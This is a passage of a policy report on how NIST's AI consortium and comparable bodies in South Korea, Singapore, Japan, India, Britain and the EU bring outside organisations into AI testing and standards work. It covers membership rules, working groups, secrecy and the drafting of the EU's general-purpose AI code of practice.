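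The House bill of 2024 would have had consortium members assess what industry and civil society needed, find gaps in the institute's work and recommend ways to fill them. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, the Future of Life Institute preferred these duties to the Senate's list of functions, although it also preferred the annual reports in a later draft of the Senate bill. The House bill would have stopped any government from using information that a company shared with NIST under the bill to regulate that company, which might have made developers more comfortable serving alongside state officials. The arrangement would have expired after six years. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

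Under the 2026 Senate bill, by contrast, only the institute and the company that supplied confidential material could see it. A developer might then share more with the institute, but the patients' group from the hospital example would lose the access to internal failure records that it could have had under the 2023 contract. The bill also denies the institute's resources to any organisation owned, controlled or influenced by the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Other foreign organisations could still join. The required quarterly consultations would make the consortium look more like an advisory committee, and the clause does not exempt it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

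Several organisations backed the bill partly because of the consortium. In the endorsements collected in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association mentioned its own membership, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the prospect of a "cross-sector consortium". The bill was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

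The June House draft borrows text from that Senate bill, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, but its section on the institute omits the consortium. It keeps only the twice-yearly meetings, and the director could invite different people each time. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The sponsors have since pursued parts of it separately. In June, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the institute into law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which does not mention a consortium. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill, introduced in July, on transparency and private audits. If the July bill became law, evaluators in the consortium could end up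 writing methods that large developers would then have to pay them to apply.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027.

### Choosing among applicants

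Suppose 100 organisations apply to join a working group on medical chatbots. They are 60 technology companies, 15 universities, 10 deployers, 8 evaluators, 5 civil society groups and 2 unions. The group can have only 20 members if it is to get any drafting done.

An open door is the simplest rule, and NIST uses something close to it for the consortium as a whole. There is no longer a deadline, and any organisation that can contribute may apply, subject to screening. This suits small groups, which do not have to prove that they matter. But if all 100 applicants come in, technology companies outnumber unions by 30 to 1, and somebody still has to pick the 20 who will draft. If NIST picked them by order of arrival, and that order were random, the chance that neither union got a place would be

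(80/100) × (79/99) ≈ 0.64.

The same calculation for the five civil society groups gives a 32% chance that none of them got in. The real chance would probably be higher, because small charities, unlike large companies, do not employ people to read the Federal Register.

NIST could instead choose the 20 most technically capable applicants. This should produce competent tests, and it fits a research contract better than any other rule. The June House draft defines capability narrowly, directing some of the institute's guidance to organisations with "a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate advanced artificial intelligence systems". If NIST used that definition for membership, the hospital, the patients' group and the nurses' union would not qualify. It could use a broader definition that counts data no developer has, such as 300 real descriptions of symptoms. But engineers would probably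 judge the applicants, and they would tend to recognise the kinds of capability they have themselves.

Reserving seats by category guarantees each group a place. Setting aside two of the 20 seats for each of the six kinds of applicant would leave eight for the strongest remaining candidates. Standards committees do something similar when they sort participants into interest categories, or groups with a similar stake, and apply balance rules to them. But some applicants are hard to sort. Cornell described itself to NIST as "a community of AI developers and users". Cisco sells technology but stressed its decade of experience in deploying AI, so it could plausibly ask for a deployer's seat. A seat reserved for unions may also stay empty if none can spare anyone to fill it, and NIST cannot use a CRADA to pay for somebody's time.

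Under the remaining rule, each constituency nominates its own representatives. This makes it harder for an agency to pick the mildest critic, and it makes representatives answerable to their constituency. It works best for groups that already have a way of choosing leaders, such as unions and trade associations. Patients have no such process, so several charities might claim to speak for them, including some that receive money from technology companies. NIST would have to decide between them, and the agency would again be choosing the representative.

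NIST could combine these rules without a new law, because its consortium manager already has final authority over the working groups. It could keep consortium membership open and reserve seats in the working groups that write drafts. Unions could nominate their own members for those seats, while NIST looked for patients' groups itself and filled the remaining seats by technical capability. The most contentious decision would then be how many seats to reserve for each kind of member.

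## What has the US consortium produced since 2024?

NIST published a great deal of AI guidance in 2024, much of it on subjects that consortium members were studying at the time. It is hard to show that members wrote any particular passage, because NIST does not appear to have released the working groups' drafts or said who wrote them. The evidence for the members' influence is mostly that the subjects and dates match.

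### Five working groups and the guidance of 2024

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists five areas in which members worked in 2024: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content, and their output, including deepfakes, is called synthetic content. The other three areas overlap. For example, trying to trick a hospital chatbot into recommending a lethal dose is red-teaming, but it is also an evaluation, and the developer learns something about the model's safety from the result.

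Three NIST publications closely match these subjects. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative systems. The report AI 100-4 reviews ways to identify synthetic content, such as watermarking. The guidance on misuse risk (AI 800-1) covers how developers can stop powerful models from helping people do serious harm.

NIST released drafts of the profile and the synthetic-content report on 29 April 2024, 81 days after the government announced the consortium's first members. In that time the members had to form groups, agree on a plan and write something NIST could use, so most of the text probably came from elsewhere. The profile's introduction credits a separate public working group on generative AI, which NIST had opened to volunteers in 2023. Consortium members may have influenced the final versions, which NIST published in July and November,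 but so may anyone who submitted a public comment.

The timing makes it more plausible that the consortium influenced the misuse guidance. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, with more advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks. In December 2024, consortium members presented work on chemical and biological misuse, which could well have shaped the second draft. But NIST had also invited public comments on the first draft, and few people work on this subject, so the same experts could have advised NIST through either the consortium or the public comments.

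### The first plenary, December 2024

Members first met in person on 7 December 2024, ten months after the launch, at the University of Maryland. They presented three pieces of work, which are the clearest public evidence of what the consortium did because NIST attributes them to members.

One output was a voluntary reporting template for the Generative AI Profile, a common form on which organisations could share their risk data and analysis. Such a form would help a hospital compare two chatbots. If both suppliers had to fill in a section on dangerous advice found in testing, the hospital could see which had found less, or had left the section blank. Without a common form, each supplier chooses what to disclose. NIST says that members presented "key findings" on how organisations could use a template, but it does not say that anyone had adopted it.

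The chemical and biological work covered capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methodology. Roughly, these mean establishing what a model can do, who might misuse it and at which step they would need its help, and how to measure that help reliably. A model that answers hard chemistry questions may add little to the danger if an attacker's main difficulty is obtaining the ingredients.

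Members also presented assessments of safeguards against intentional misuse, including misuse of models that developers offer as a service. Developers run these models on their own computers, so they can watch for suspicious requests and block accounts.

Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, praised the members for "selflessly working with one another". That is generous to companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, but it suggests that competitors were willing to work together. NIST did not name the members who presented or include their findings in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the members' work on these three subjects.

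### The revised agreement of 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This left the consortium in an awkward position, because NIST had founded it "in service of the priorities and taskings" in that order.

In March, WIRED reported that NIST had sent its outside partners new terms. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, EMEA Tribune's repost of the article, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also removed references to labelling synthetic content and to tools for tracking where content came from.

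NIST does not appear to have published that agreement. When it updated the consortium's main public page on 14 March 2025, it kept the reference to "trustworthy and responsible AI" and still listed tools for authenticating digital content among the consortium's nine tasks. If WIRED was right about the private terms, members were by then working under a different description from the one NIST was giving the public.

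The public wording has since changed to reflect the deletions that WIRED reported, but it does not mention ideological bias, the reported addition. The 2023 notice named 17 fields of expertise, and NIST's current application page names 11. NIST has dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which study a system together with the people and organisations around it. It has added security vulnerabilities as a field.

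These lists matter because applicants have to say what they can contribute. A university group that studies whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to people writing in their second language could have applied in 2023 as specialists in fairness. It can still apply today as specialists in testing, but it has less reason to think NIST wants that study.

*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) contrasted the new directive with NIST's long-guarded reputation for being apolitical. The original terms also came from a president's order, so they were not free of politics. But measurement takes years, so a research group cannot easily change what it measures with each new president.

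### Eighteen months of near silence

After the plenary, NIST said almost nothing publicly about the consortium for nearly 18 months. It had expected to take applications from new members in 2025 but did not until May 2026.

The institute that the consortium was supposed to support narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). NIST's June fact sheet, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), mentions the consortium in half a sentence, as "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members", without naming it.

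The White House gave the consortium a new purpose on 23 July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, a list of over 90 recommended policies. The plan recommended convening "the NIST AI Consortium" to develop measurement science. NIST had already used that name informally on its website in March. Eight months after the plan, NIST's slides for its advisory committee still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium under "Looking Ahead".

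It is unclear how much work continued in the meantime. In its notice of 29 May 2026, NIST described the consortium's research as "ongoing", but the same day it announced that it was "restarting" the chemical and biological security group. In July, it said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The last two statements suggest that the consortium had not been in full operation, though some members may have carried on quietly.

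### What the new wording changed

NIST kept much of its 2023 language in the 2026 notice. It still wants a "new measurement science" to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable" techniques and metrics. The main change is in what these techniques are supposed to promote.

| Date | Text | What the techniques should promote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding notice, NIST | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
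| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, as quoted by NIST | "the development of AI" |
| May 2026 | Renaming notice, NIST | "the development and use of AI" |
| July 2026 | Statement that members may publish, NIST | "innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | Application page, NIST | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The last change follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. Under the same order, NASA has been rewriting its public pages, including *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

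When NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, announced the new name, he reused a sentence from the 2023 founding notice that gave four reasons for expanding NIST's work on AI measurement. He kept the aim of encouraging innovation but omitted managing the broad risks of AI, helping protect "the public and our planet", and reducing market uncertainties.

The National and FedScoop both treated the loss of the word "safety" as part of a wider shift under President Trump, and FedScoop traced the new scope to the Action Plan. NIST said in May that "some" of the previous work would continue, and in July that "much" of it would. One of NIST's new aims for the consortium, promoting the use of AI developed in the United States, could matter more in practice than the new name, because a hospital that reads test results needs to believe that the testers were impartial. The aim is also odd for members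 such as Canva, an Australian company, and Cohere, a Canadian one.

NIST's March 2025 page still included the promise to be "open and transparent", although the members' agreement reportedly no longer referred to safety by then. On the current application page, NIST has cut "open and transparent" but kept the rest of the sentence, which says the work will "provide a hub for interested parties".

### The six new task groups

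Three of the six task groups work on evaluation in general. One is to help write a zero draft, or preliminary standard, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Another is to identify the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, with input from different sectors.

The annotation group is meant to support a tool kit for NIST's programme on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Annotation presumably means having people label what a system did, and a test result can depend on those labels. For example, if a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest and call back if the pain gets worse, one nurse may mark the answer as dangerous and another as acceptable, so the failure rate depends on which nurse marked it.

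A documentation group is to produce templates, or "cards", for developers to describe their datasets, models, systems and tests. The restarted chemical and biological group is to share insights about measurement in that field.

The remaining group is called BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. It will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It aims to let analysts use language models with confidence. The inclusion of misinformation is a little surprising, because the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to it from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST still seems free to study misinformation as a defect in the models that analysts use.

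Red teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups, although BENGAL's work on attacks covers some of the same topics. PolicyRisk's automated summary of the May notice also lists authenticating digital content as a consortium focus area. If that is accurate, NIST has brought back a subject similar to one it reportedly deleted in 2025. According to the summary, NIST may also set up separate groups for national-security research and will alone decide which members can take part.

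### How a zero draft leaves NIST

NIST started its zero drafts project in March 2025 to address complaints that AI standards take too long to write and that too few kinds of people help write them. Standards bodies find it hard to fix both problems because each additional participant can slow the work.

NIST first proposes topics and asks the public which ones matter. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the document to a private standards body as a proposal.

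For the TEVV draft, NIST has named INCITS/AI as that body. INCITS/AI is a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) gives the same route for the documentation draft. INCITS/AI would have to propose the draft as a new project to SC 42, a subcommittee run jointly by the international organisations ISO and IEC, and SC 42 would have to accept it. Either committee could decline the project.

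NIST published outlines for the two pilot drafts in 2025, one on TEVV in July and one on documentation in September. By the end of July 2026 it had a full draft on documentation, but TEVV was still an outline. Comments on the full draft closed on 16 September, and NIST has said that the next revision may be the final one. The full draft came about 16 months after the project started, before any standards committee had begun its own work.

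The documentation draft has templates for describing datasets and models to the public. A template would be useful to the hospital if it had a field for the source of the training data. A buyer who saw that all the medical questions came from textbooks would have reason to worry about how the model would handle patients who describe a heart attack as a tight feeling. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, reports in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that NIST thinks templates would particularly help organisations that cannot afford to develop their own.

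NIST says the TEVV draft will provide a general framework and will not focus on specific methods, so it would help the hospital plan a test but would not supply the questions or the pass mark.

Anyone can comment on a zero draft, and comments become part of the public record. A patients' group can therefore influence this work without joining the consortium or accepting its restrictions. Open comment is good for the drafts, but it makes the consortium's contribution harder to identify. NIST released the documentation draft in July 2026, before it expected the consortium to resume in earnest, so the new task groups can take little credit for it. Any contribution from them will have to come in the revision or in the TEVV draft.

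### What members may say

NIST published its rules for members' public statements on 29 July 2026, in answer to a question about LinkedIn. Members had apparently asked whether they could write that they were excited to belong to the consortium. NIST replied with its fixed three-sentence wording and added that "any further public statements should not be made".

NIST has a reasonable case for controlling how members use its name, since a start-up could easily use its membership as an advertisement, but a rule against claiming endorsement would have been enough to prevent that. Under the broader rule, a member cannot tell a journalist whether or how often its task group has met. NIST also has to clear opinion articles, so a member that wants to criticise the consortium in one has to send it to NIST first.

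### Since August 2026

Neither NIST's consortium pages nor the press appear to have reported any meetings or results from the new task groups since August. Four months is a short time for research, and the members may be doing work they have not made public. The main public change has been to the membership list, which NIST updated on 20 October.

The list has 190 entries, but three universities appear twice, so it names about 187 organisations. That is roughly a third fewer than the 290 that NIST counted in March. NIST does not explain the difference, but it may be listing only the members that have signed the 2026 amendment, in which case some of the others could still return.

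Of the 32 early members whose published statements were sorted by role in the previous section, 17 are still on the list. The 15 missing members include California's state government and all four deployers, one of which was Cleveland Clinic. AIandYou and Benefits Data Trust, the two groups that seemed to work mainly for the wider public, are also gone. Benefits Data Trust shut down in 2024, so its absence is unrelated to NIST's new terms, and other members may also have had their own reasons. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a provisional member in 2024, is not on the list either.

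The consortium still includes some organisations of these kinds. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and Citigroup are deployers, and the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum represent parts of the public. The Future of Life Institute, which was not a member in 2024, has since joined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are all listed as members.

### Was the consortium really so opaque?

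In May 2026, FedScoop noted the lack of public records and wrote that it had been unclear from the beginning what the consortium was doing. The second criticism is slightly too harsh, because NIST listed nine tasks in the founding notice, and its account of the plenary describes a meeting and three areas of progress.

FedScoop was right on the main point. A list of tasks is a plan, and the plenary announcement is a summary by the agency that ran the project. Outsiders cannot use either to check a finding or see which members disagreed with it. NIST credits the consortium with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement), but does not name a method that members developed or an organisation that uses one. The unpublished files may contain good work, but only NIST is free to release it. After nearly three years, readers can reasonably give NIST's claim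 little weight until it releases that work.

The secrecy also made the consortium easier to redirect. If the working groups had published their plans in 2024, anyone could have seen in 2025 which projects NIST had stopped, and members who cared about those projects could have tried to continue them elsewhere. As it was, NIST could change the terms by amendment, and a member that objected could do little except leave. NIST now warns applicants that activities are "subject to change based upon current NIST and U.S. Government priorities".

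Dependence on the government helped the consortium in one respect. The Action Plan narrowed the consortium's purpose, but also gave NIST a reason to revive it rather than let it lapse. An independent body would have needed its own money to survive 18 months without government interest.

Finished documents are less vulnerable to political change than the consortium is. An administration can order NIST to rewrite the AI Risk Management Framework, as the current one has, but companies can keep using the copies they have. If SC 42 turns a zero draft into an international standard, the US government could not withdraw it alone, because other countries would also have a say. The reporting template from the 2024 plenary lacks this protection unless NIST or its authors publish it.

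## How do other governments bring outsiders into their AI safety institutes?

### South Korea's research consortium

South Korea has the closest foreign counterpart to the US consortium, though with far fewer members. Twenty-four companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum of understanding when the country's AI safety institute opened in November 2024, agreeing to work together on research, policymaking and evaluation (The Korea Times, 2024). The signatories included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT and Seoul National University. Such memoranda usually create few enforceable duties, so a Korean member probably commits to less than an organisation that signs NIST's contract.

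The Korea AI Safety Institute wants members to work in small groups on specific projects. Its *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* proposes passing their findings to the Korean government as advice and to other countries' institutes as research. At the opening, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that each company and university had "presented what they can contribute", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. He had only eight seconded staff at the time, so he needed their help. He also wanted to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles for companies. But the institute describes its partners as industry, academia and research institutes, so a patients' group that knew how a hospital chatbot had failed would have no obvious way to join.

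In January 2025, Kim planned to build a risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. It is unclear whether they finished it. In March 2026 the institute published a smaller project, a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on AI risks. The institute says in its announcement, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), that it added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members.

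### Singapore's foundation with two tiers

In 2023, Singapore's government created the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit company, to develop open-source tools for testing AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, owns the foundation. Singapore's AI safety institute is a different body, based at Nanyang Technological University.

Organisations can join the AI Verify Foundation as premier or general members, on terms set out in separate membership agreements. Under the foundation's charter, each premier member appoints one person to a governing committee that guides the strategy and the development of the tools. Only these representatives, and not general members, can vote. Two-thirds of them make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. With nine premier members, for example, six could hold a meeting and four of those six could settle a question.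 The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

Some voters who help decide what the free testing tools will do have a commercial interest in them. Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek, hopes to sell testing. It said in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* that it was committed to developing third-party AI test labs.

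The foundation limits the damage this could cause by releasing all its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. If premier members made a test too easy, a university that had never joined could find the problem in the code and publish a harder version. Members own what they build with the code, so they also have less reason to take a good idea elsewhere than they would under NIST's public-domain rule.

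The foundation has also brought deployers into its work. In a 2025 pilot, it paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, who examined the products in their actual setting. A deployer such as a hospital has a practical reason to take part, since it gets its own system tested.

### Japan's working groups

Japan's government put outsiders inside the structure of its AI safety institute. Twelve ministries and five public research and technology bodies take part in the institute, which opened in February 2024. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director handles its projects, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). In March 2025 the steering committee set up a business working group, which had more than 30 participating organisations by March 2026.

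The group has four subgroups, on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank, runs the secretariat. The healthcare and robotics subgroups choose a real use of AI and list what could go wrong. They then write test scenarios, try them out and turn the results into a guide. In 2025 the robotics subgroup worked on a robot that carries orders in a café and another that people steer remotely.

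The healthcare subgroup has the same conflict of interest as the US consortium, because its leader, Ubie, is a start-up that makes a symptom checker. The subgroup worked out how to apply the institute's ten existing evaluation criteria at each stage of developing health software that Japan does not regulate as a medical device. The conformity subgroup consists of the institute, a research body and organisations that accredit, certify or write standards, and includes no AI developer. Its members have less to gain from a lenient test, although certifiers might gain from rules that require more certification.

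In slides from the group's March 2026 meeting, the Japan AI Safety Institute listed what each subgroup would publish for its first year: guides for healthcare and robotics, a data-quality checklist with an updated guidebook, and a report on conformity assessment. The institute announced the publication of the conformity assessment report in *Release of FY 2025 Conformity Assessment Sub-Working Group Activity Report*. The report sets out issues but does not yet propose a certification scheme.

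About ten companies also advise on the institute's free evaluation tool, released in September 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes their task as avoiding both unsafe AI and "safe but inconvenient AI", which costs too much or drives users away. Companies are better placed to notice when AI is inconvenient than when it is unsafe.

The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that its many partner bodies have different rules for handling information, and that its layers of governance make it hard to act quickly. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. Japan's cabinet has decided to roughly double that number, but this will not reduce the number of ministries involved.

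### India and Britain: partners and grants

India announced its institute in January 2025, using a hub-and-spoke model. The government's IndiaAI Mission sets the direction, and universities and research institutes do most of the work. The mission had already chosen eight research projects in 2024, on subjects such as reducing bias and making a model "unlearn" particular training data. In 2025 it invited academic institutions to apply as partners. The arrangement spreads public money and expertise around a large country, but it gives companies and civil society no comparable role. There is little public evidence of what the partners have achieved together, beyond their individual projects.

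The UK AI Security Institute brings in outsiders for particular jobs instead of through a membership body. It has about 200 staff, by the Japan AI Safety Institute's count, so it can do much of its own testing. Its predecessor worked with specialist organisations such as RAND and Apollo Research in 2023. In 2024 the institute opened a £4 million funding round, with grants of up to £200,000 each, for research on AI's risks to society.

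The UK AI Security Institute's largest programme of this kind is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first round had funded about 60 projects in eight countries.

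A grant gives a small university team or charity money to pay people, which NIST cannot do through a CRADA. Grantees usually publish under their own names, so readers can also see who found what. But grantees work on questions that somebody else has chosen and have no say in what the institute does next. Developers also help pay for research on the safety of their own type of product, which is awkward. The institute selects the projects, which helps, but it might hesitate to fund one that would embarrass a major donor.

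### The EU code of practice: who could take part

The European Union gave outsiders a more specific job, which was to help draft a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, sets duties for these companies but leaves much of the detail to the code. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it is obeying the law. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, ran the drafting and also helps enforce the Act, so developers were in effect negotiating with their future regulator.

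The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different entry conditions for each group. Developers and other businesses had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps to do so. Civil society groups needed a physical presence there and evidence that they represented people whom the code would affect. Academics and independent experts could live anywhere, but they had to prove their expertise and took part as individuals. Every organisation had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. All participants were unpaid.

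These conditions covered whom an applicant represented, which NIST's letter of interest did not. They were also stricter for some groups than for others. An American developer that sold a chatbot in France could join, but an American patients' group could not unless it had an office in the EU. A small French patients' group might not have represented enough people to qualify, and the AI Office advised such groups to work through a larger organisation.

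Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They could join any of four working groups: transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and companies' internal risk management. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable or widely used models.

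### Thirteen experts and four drafts

The EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to draft its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The experts were unpaid, had to declare their interests and could have no financial interest that might affect their impartiality. Other participants commented on the code but did not write it or vote on it. Three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

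The chairs had a lot to read in little time. They published the first draft in November 2024, took written comments until 28 November, and published the second draft on 19 December. The European Commission reported that they received 354 submissions. Over the 21 days between the deadline and the second draft, that was about 17 submissions a day, in addition to what the chairs had heard in meetings. With so little time for each submission, a short conversation with a chair was probably worth more than a long written comment.

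The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, with 19 days for comments. The AI Office had planned to finish in April but published the final code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

### Separate meetings for developers

Unlike other participants, developers had direct access to the chairs. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops in each drafting round, on the grounds that the code was mainly for them. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, and the chairs used it, along with about 430 responses to a public consultation, to write the first draft.

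In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the AI Office promised to share "high-level" minutes with all participants. But it held the discussions under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A rights group could therefore learn of an objection to a measure without learning which company had raised it, and that would have made the objection harder to answer.

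Developers may be more candid about security without competitors' customers and campaigners present. This is a decent argument for some private sessions with them, but it does not explain why other groups had to wait so long for theirs. According to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the fourth round of developer workshops took place in late March 2025. The Commission did not say until the third draft, that same month, that the chairs planned to invite civil society and companies that build on others' models to further discussions.

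### What civil society objected to

In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations objected that the chairs' third draft of the code had moved fundamental-rights risks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images into an appendix of voluntary measures. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the code.

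The sequence of events fits the campaigners' account. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and the requirements on these risks were then weaker in the third draft. This does not prove that the workshops caused the change, because the chairs also had to stay within the AI Act and the US government was pressing the Commission too. The campaigners have stronger evidence for their claim about access, which the Commission's own timetable supports.

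Complaints about access continued until the end. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies, alleging that consultancies hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the closing phase.

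Some critics thought the process favoured the other side. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the rules "overly prescriptive" and described the working groups' leaders as "members of civil society". Complaints from both sides do not show that the process was balanced, since one side could be wrong.

The final code restored part of what civil society had lost. Developers of the most advanced models must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but these are not among the four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. WITNESS, a human-rights group, called the final code a significant step but criticised the "closed-doors process" with industry.

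### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that on 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced 26 signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter. Most of the best-known Western developers are still on it, and Meta must comply with the AI Act by other means.

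Few companies build such models, so a small number of signatures is not a sign of failure. A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). This code covers deployers as well as developers, so many more organisations had a reason to sign.

Signatories have since gained another channel by setting up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026 and works on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). If the taskforce decides what a vague measure means in practice, developers will have shaped the code again without the other participants present.

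### Permanent seats under the AI Act

The AI Act also created two lasting bodies with firmer rules on membership. One, the advisory forum, gives the Commission advice from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial against non-commercial interests, and large companies against small ones. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can extend to four years. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and Europe's three main standards organisations have permanent seats.

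The experts on the EU AI Act's scientific panel must be independent of AI developers. They serve as individuals, so the Act reserves no seats for industry or civil society, but it does require fair representation by gender and geography. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk, which can lead to an investigation.

The forum fixes one weakness of the code process because the law requires it to have balanced membership, and excluded groups can cite that rule. But it is only required to meet twice a year, and the Commission can ignore its advice. A patients' group with a seat on the forum might still have less influence than a developer that attends regular workshops. Both bodies are too new to judge by their results.

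### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who pays | Who may join | Who decides | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's consortium | Memorandum of understanding | Government funds the institute; members' costs unclear | Companies, universities, research institutes | Government gives policy direction; institute coordinates | Members' examples in the Korean edition of an international report |
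| Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | Government-owned non-profit company | Government and members, under separate agreements | Any interested organisation | Premier members' representatives | Open-source testing tools and documentation |
| Japan's business working group | Subcommittee of the institute | Government funds the institute; members give staff time | Mainly private organisations, with public bodies | Institute's steering committee | Conformity report, data-quality guidebook; sector guides planned in March 2026 |
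| India's partner network | Government hub with academic partners | Government | Academic and research institutions | Government | Individual research projects; little about the network |
| British grants and contracts | Funding agreements | Government, developers, foundations | Applicants who win funding | Institute, with its co-funders | Grantees' research |
| EU code of practice | Drafting process under the AI Act | Commission; participants and chairs unpaid | Eligible businesses, civil society groups and experts | Chairs drafted; Commission and member states assessed the result | Three drafts and a final code |
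| EU forum and panel | Permanent bodies under the AI Act | EU, with member states paying for some expert work | Organisations and experts appointed by the Commission | Members advise; Commission acts | Act requires a yearly public report from the forum |

### Which differences affected the results

Groups that had a specific document to write have the clearest results. The EU's chairs produced four versions of a code in about eight months, and Japan's subgroups had drafts ready after a year. South Korea's members agreed to work on research, policymaking and evaluation in general, and their public results are hard to find. Size does not explain the difference, because the EU process had about 40 times as many participants as South Korea's consortium. The EU and Japan also hired organisations to handle administration, which may have mattered as much as the narrow task.

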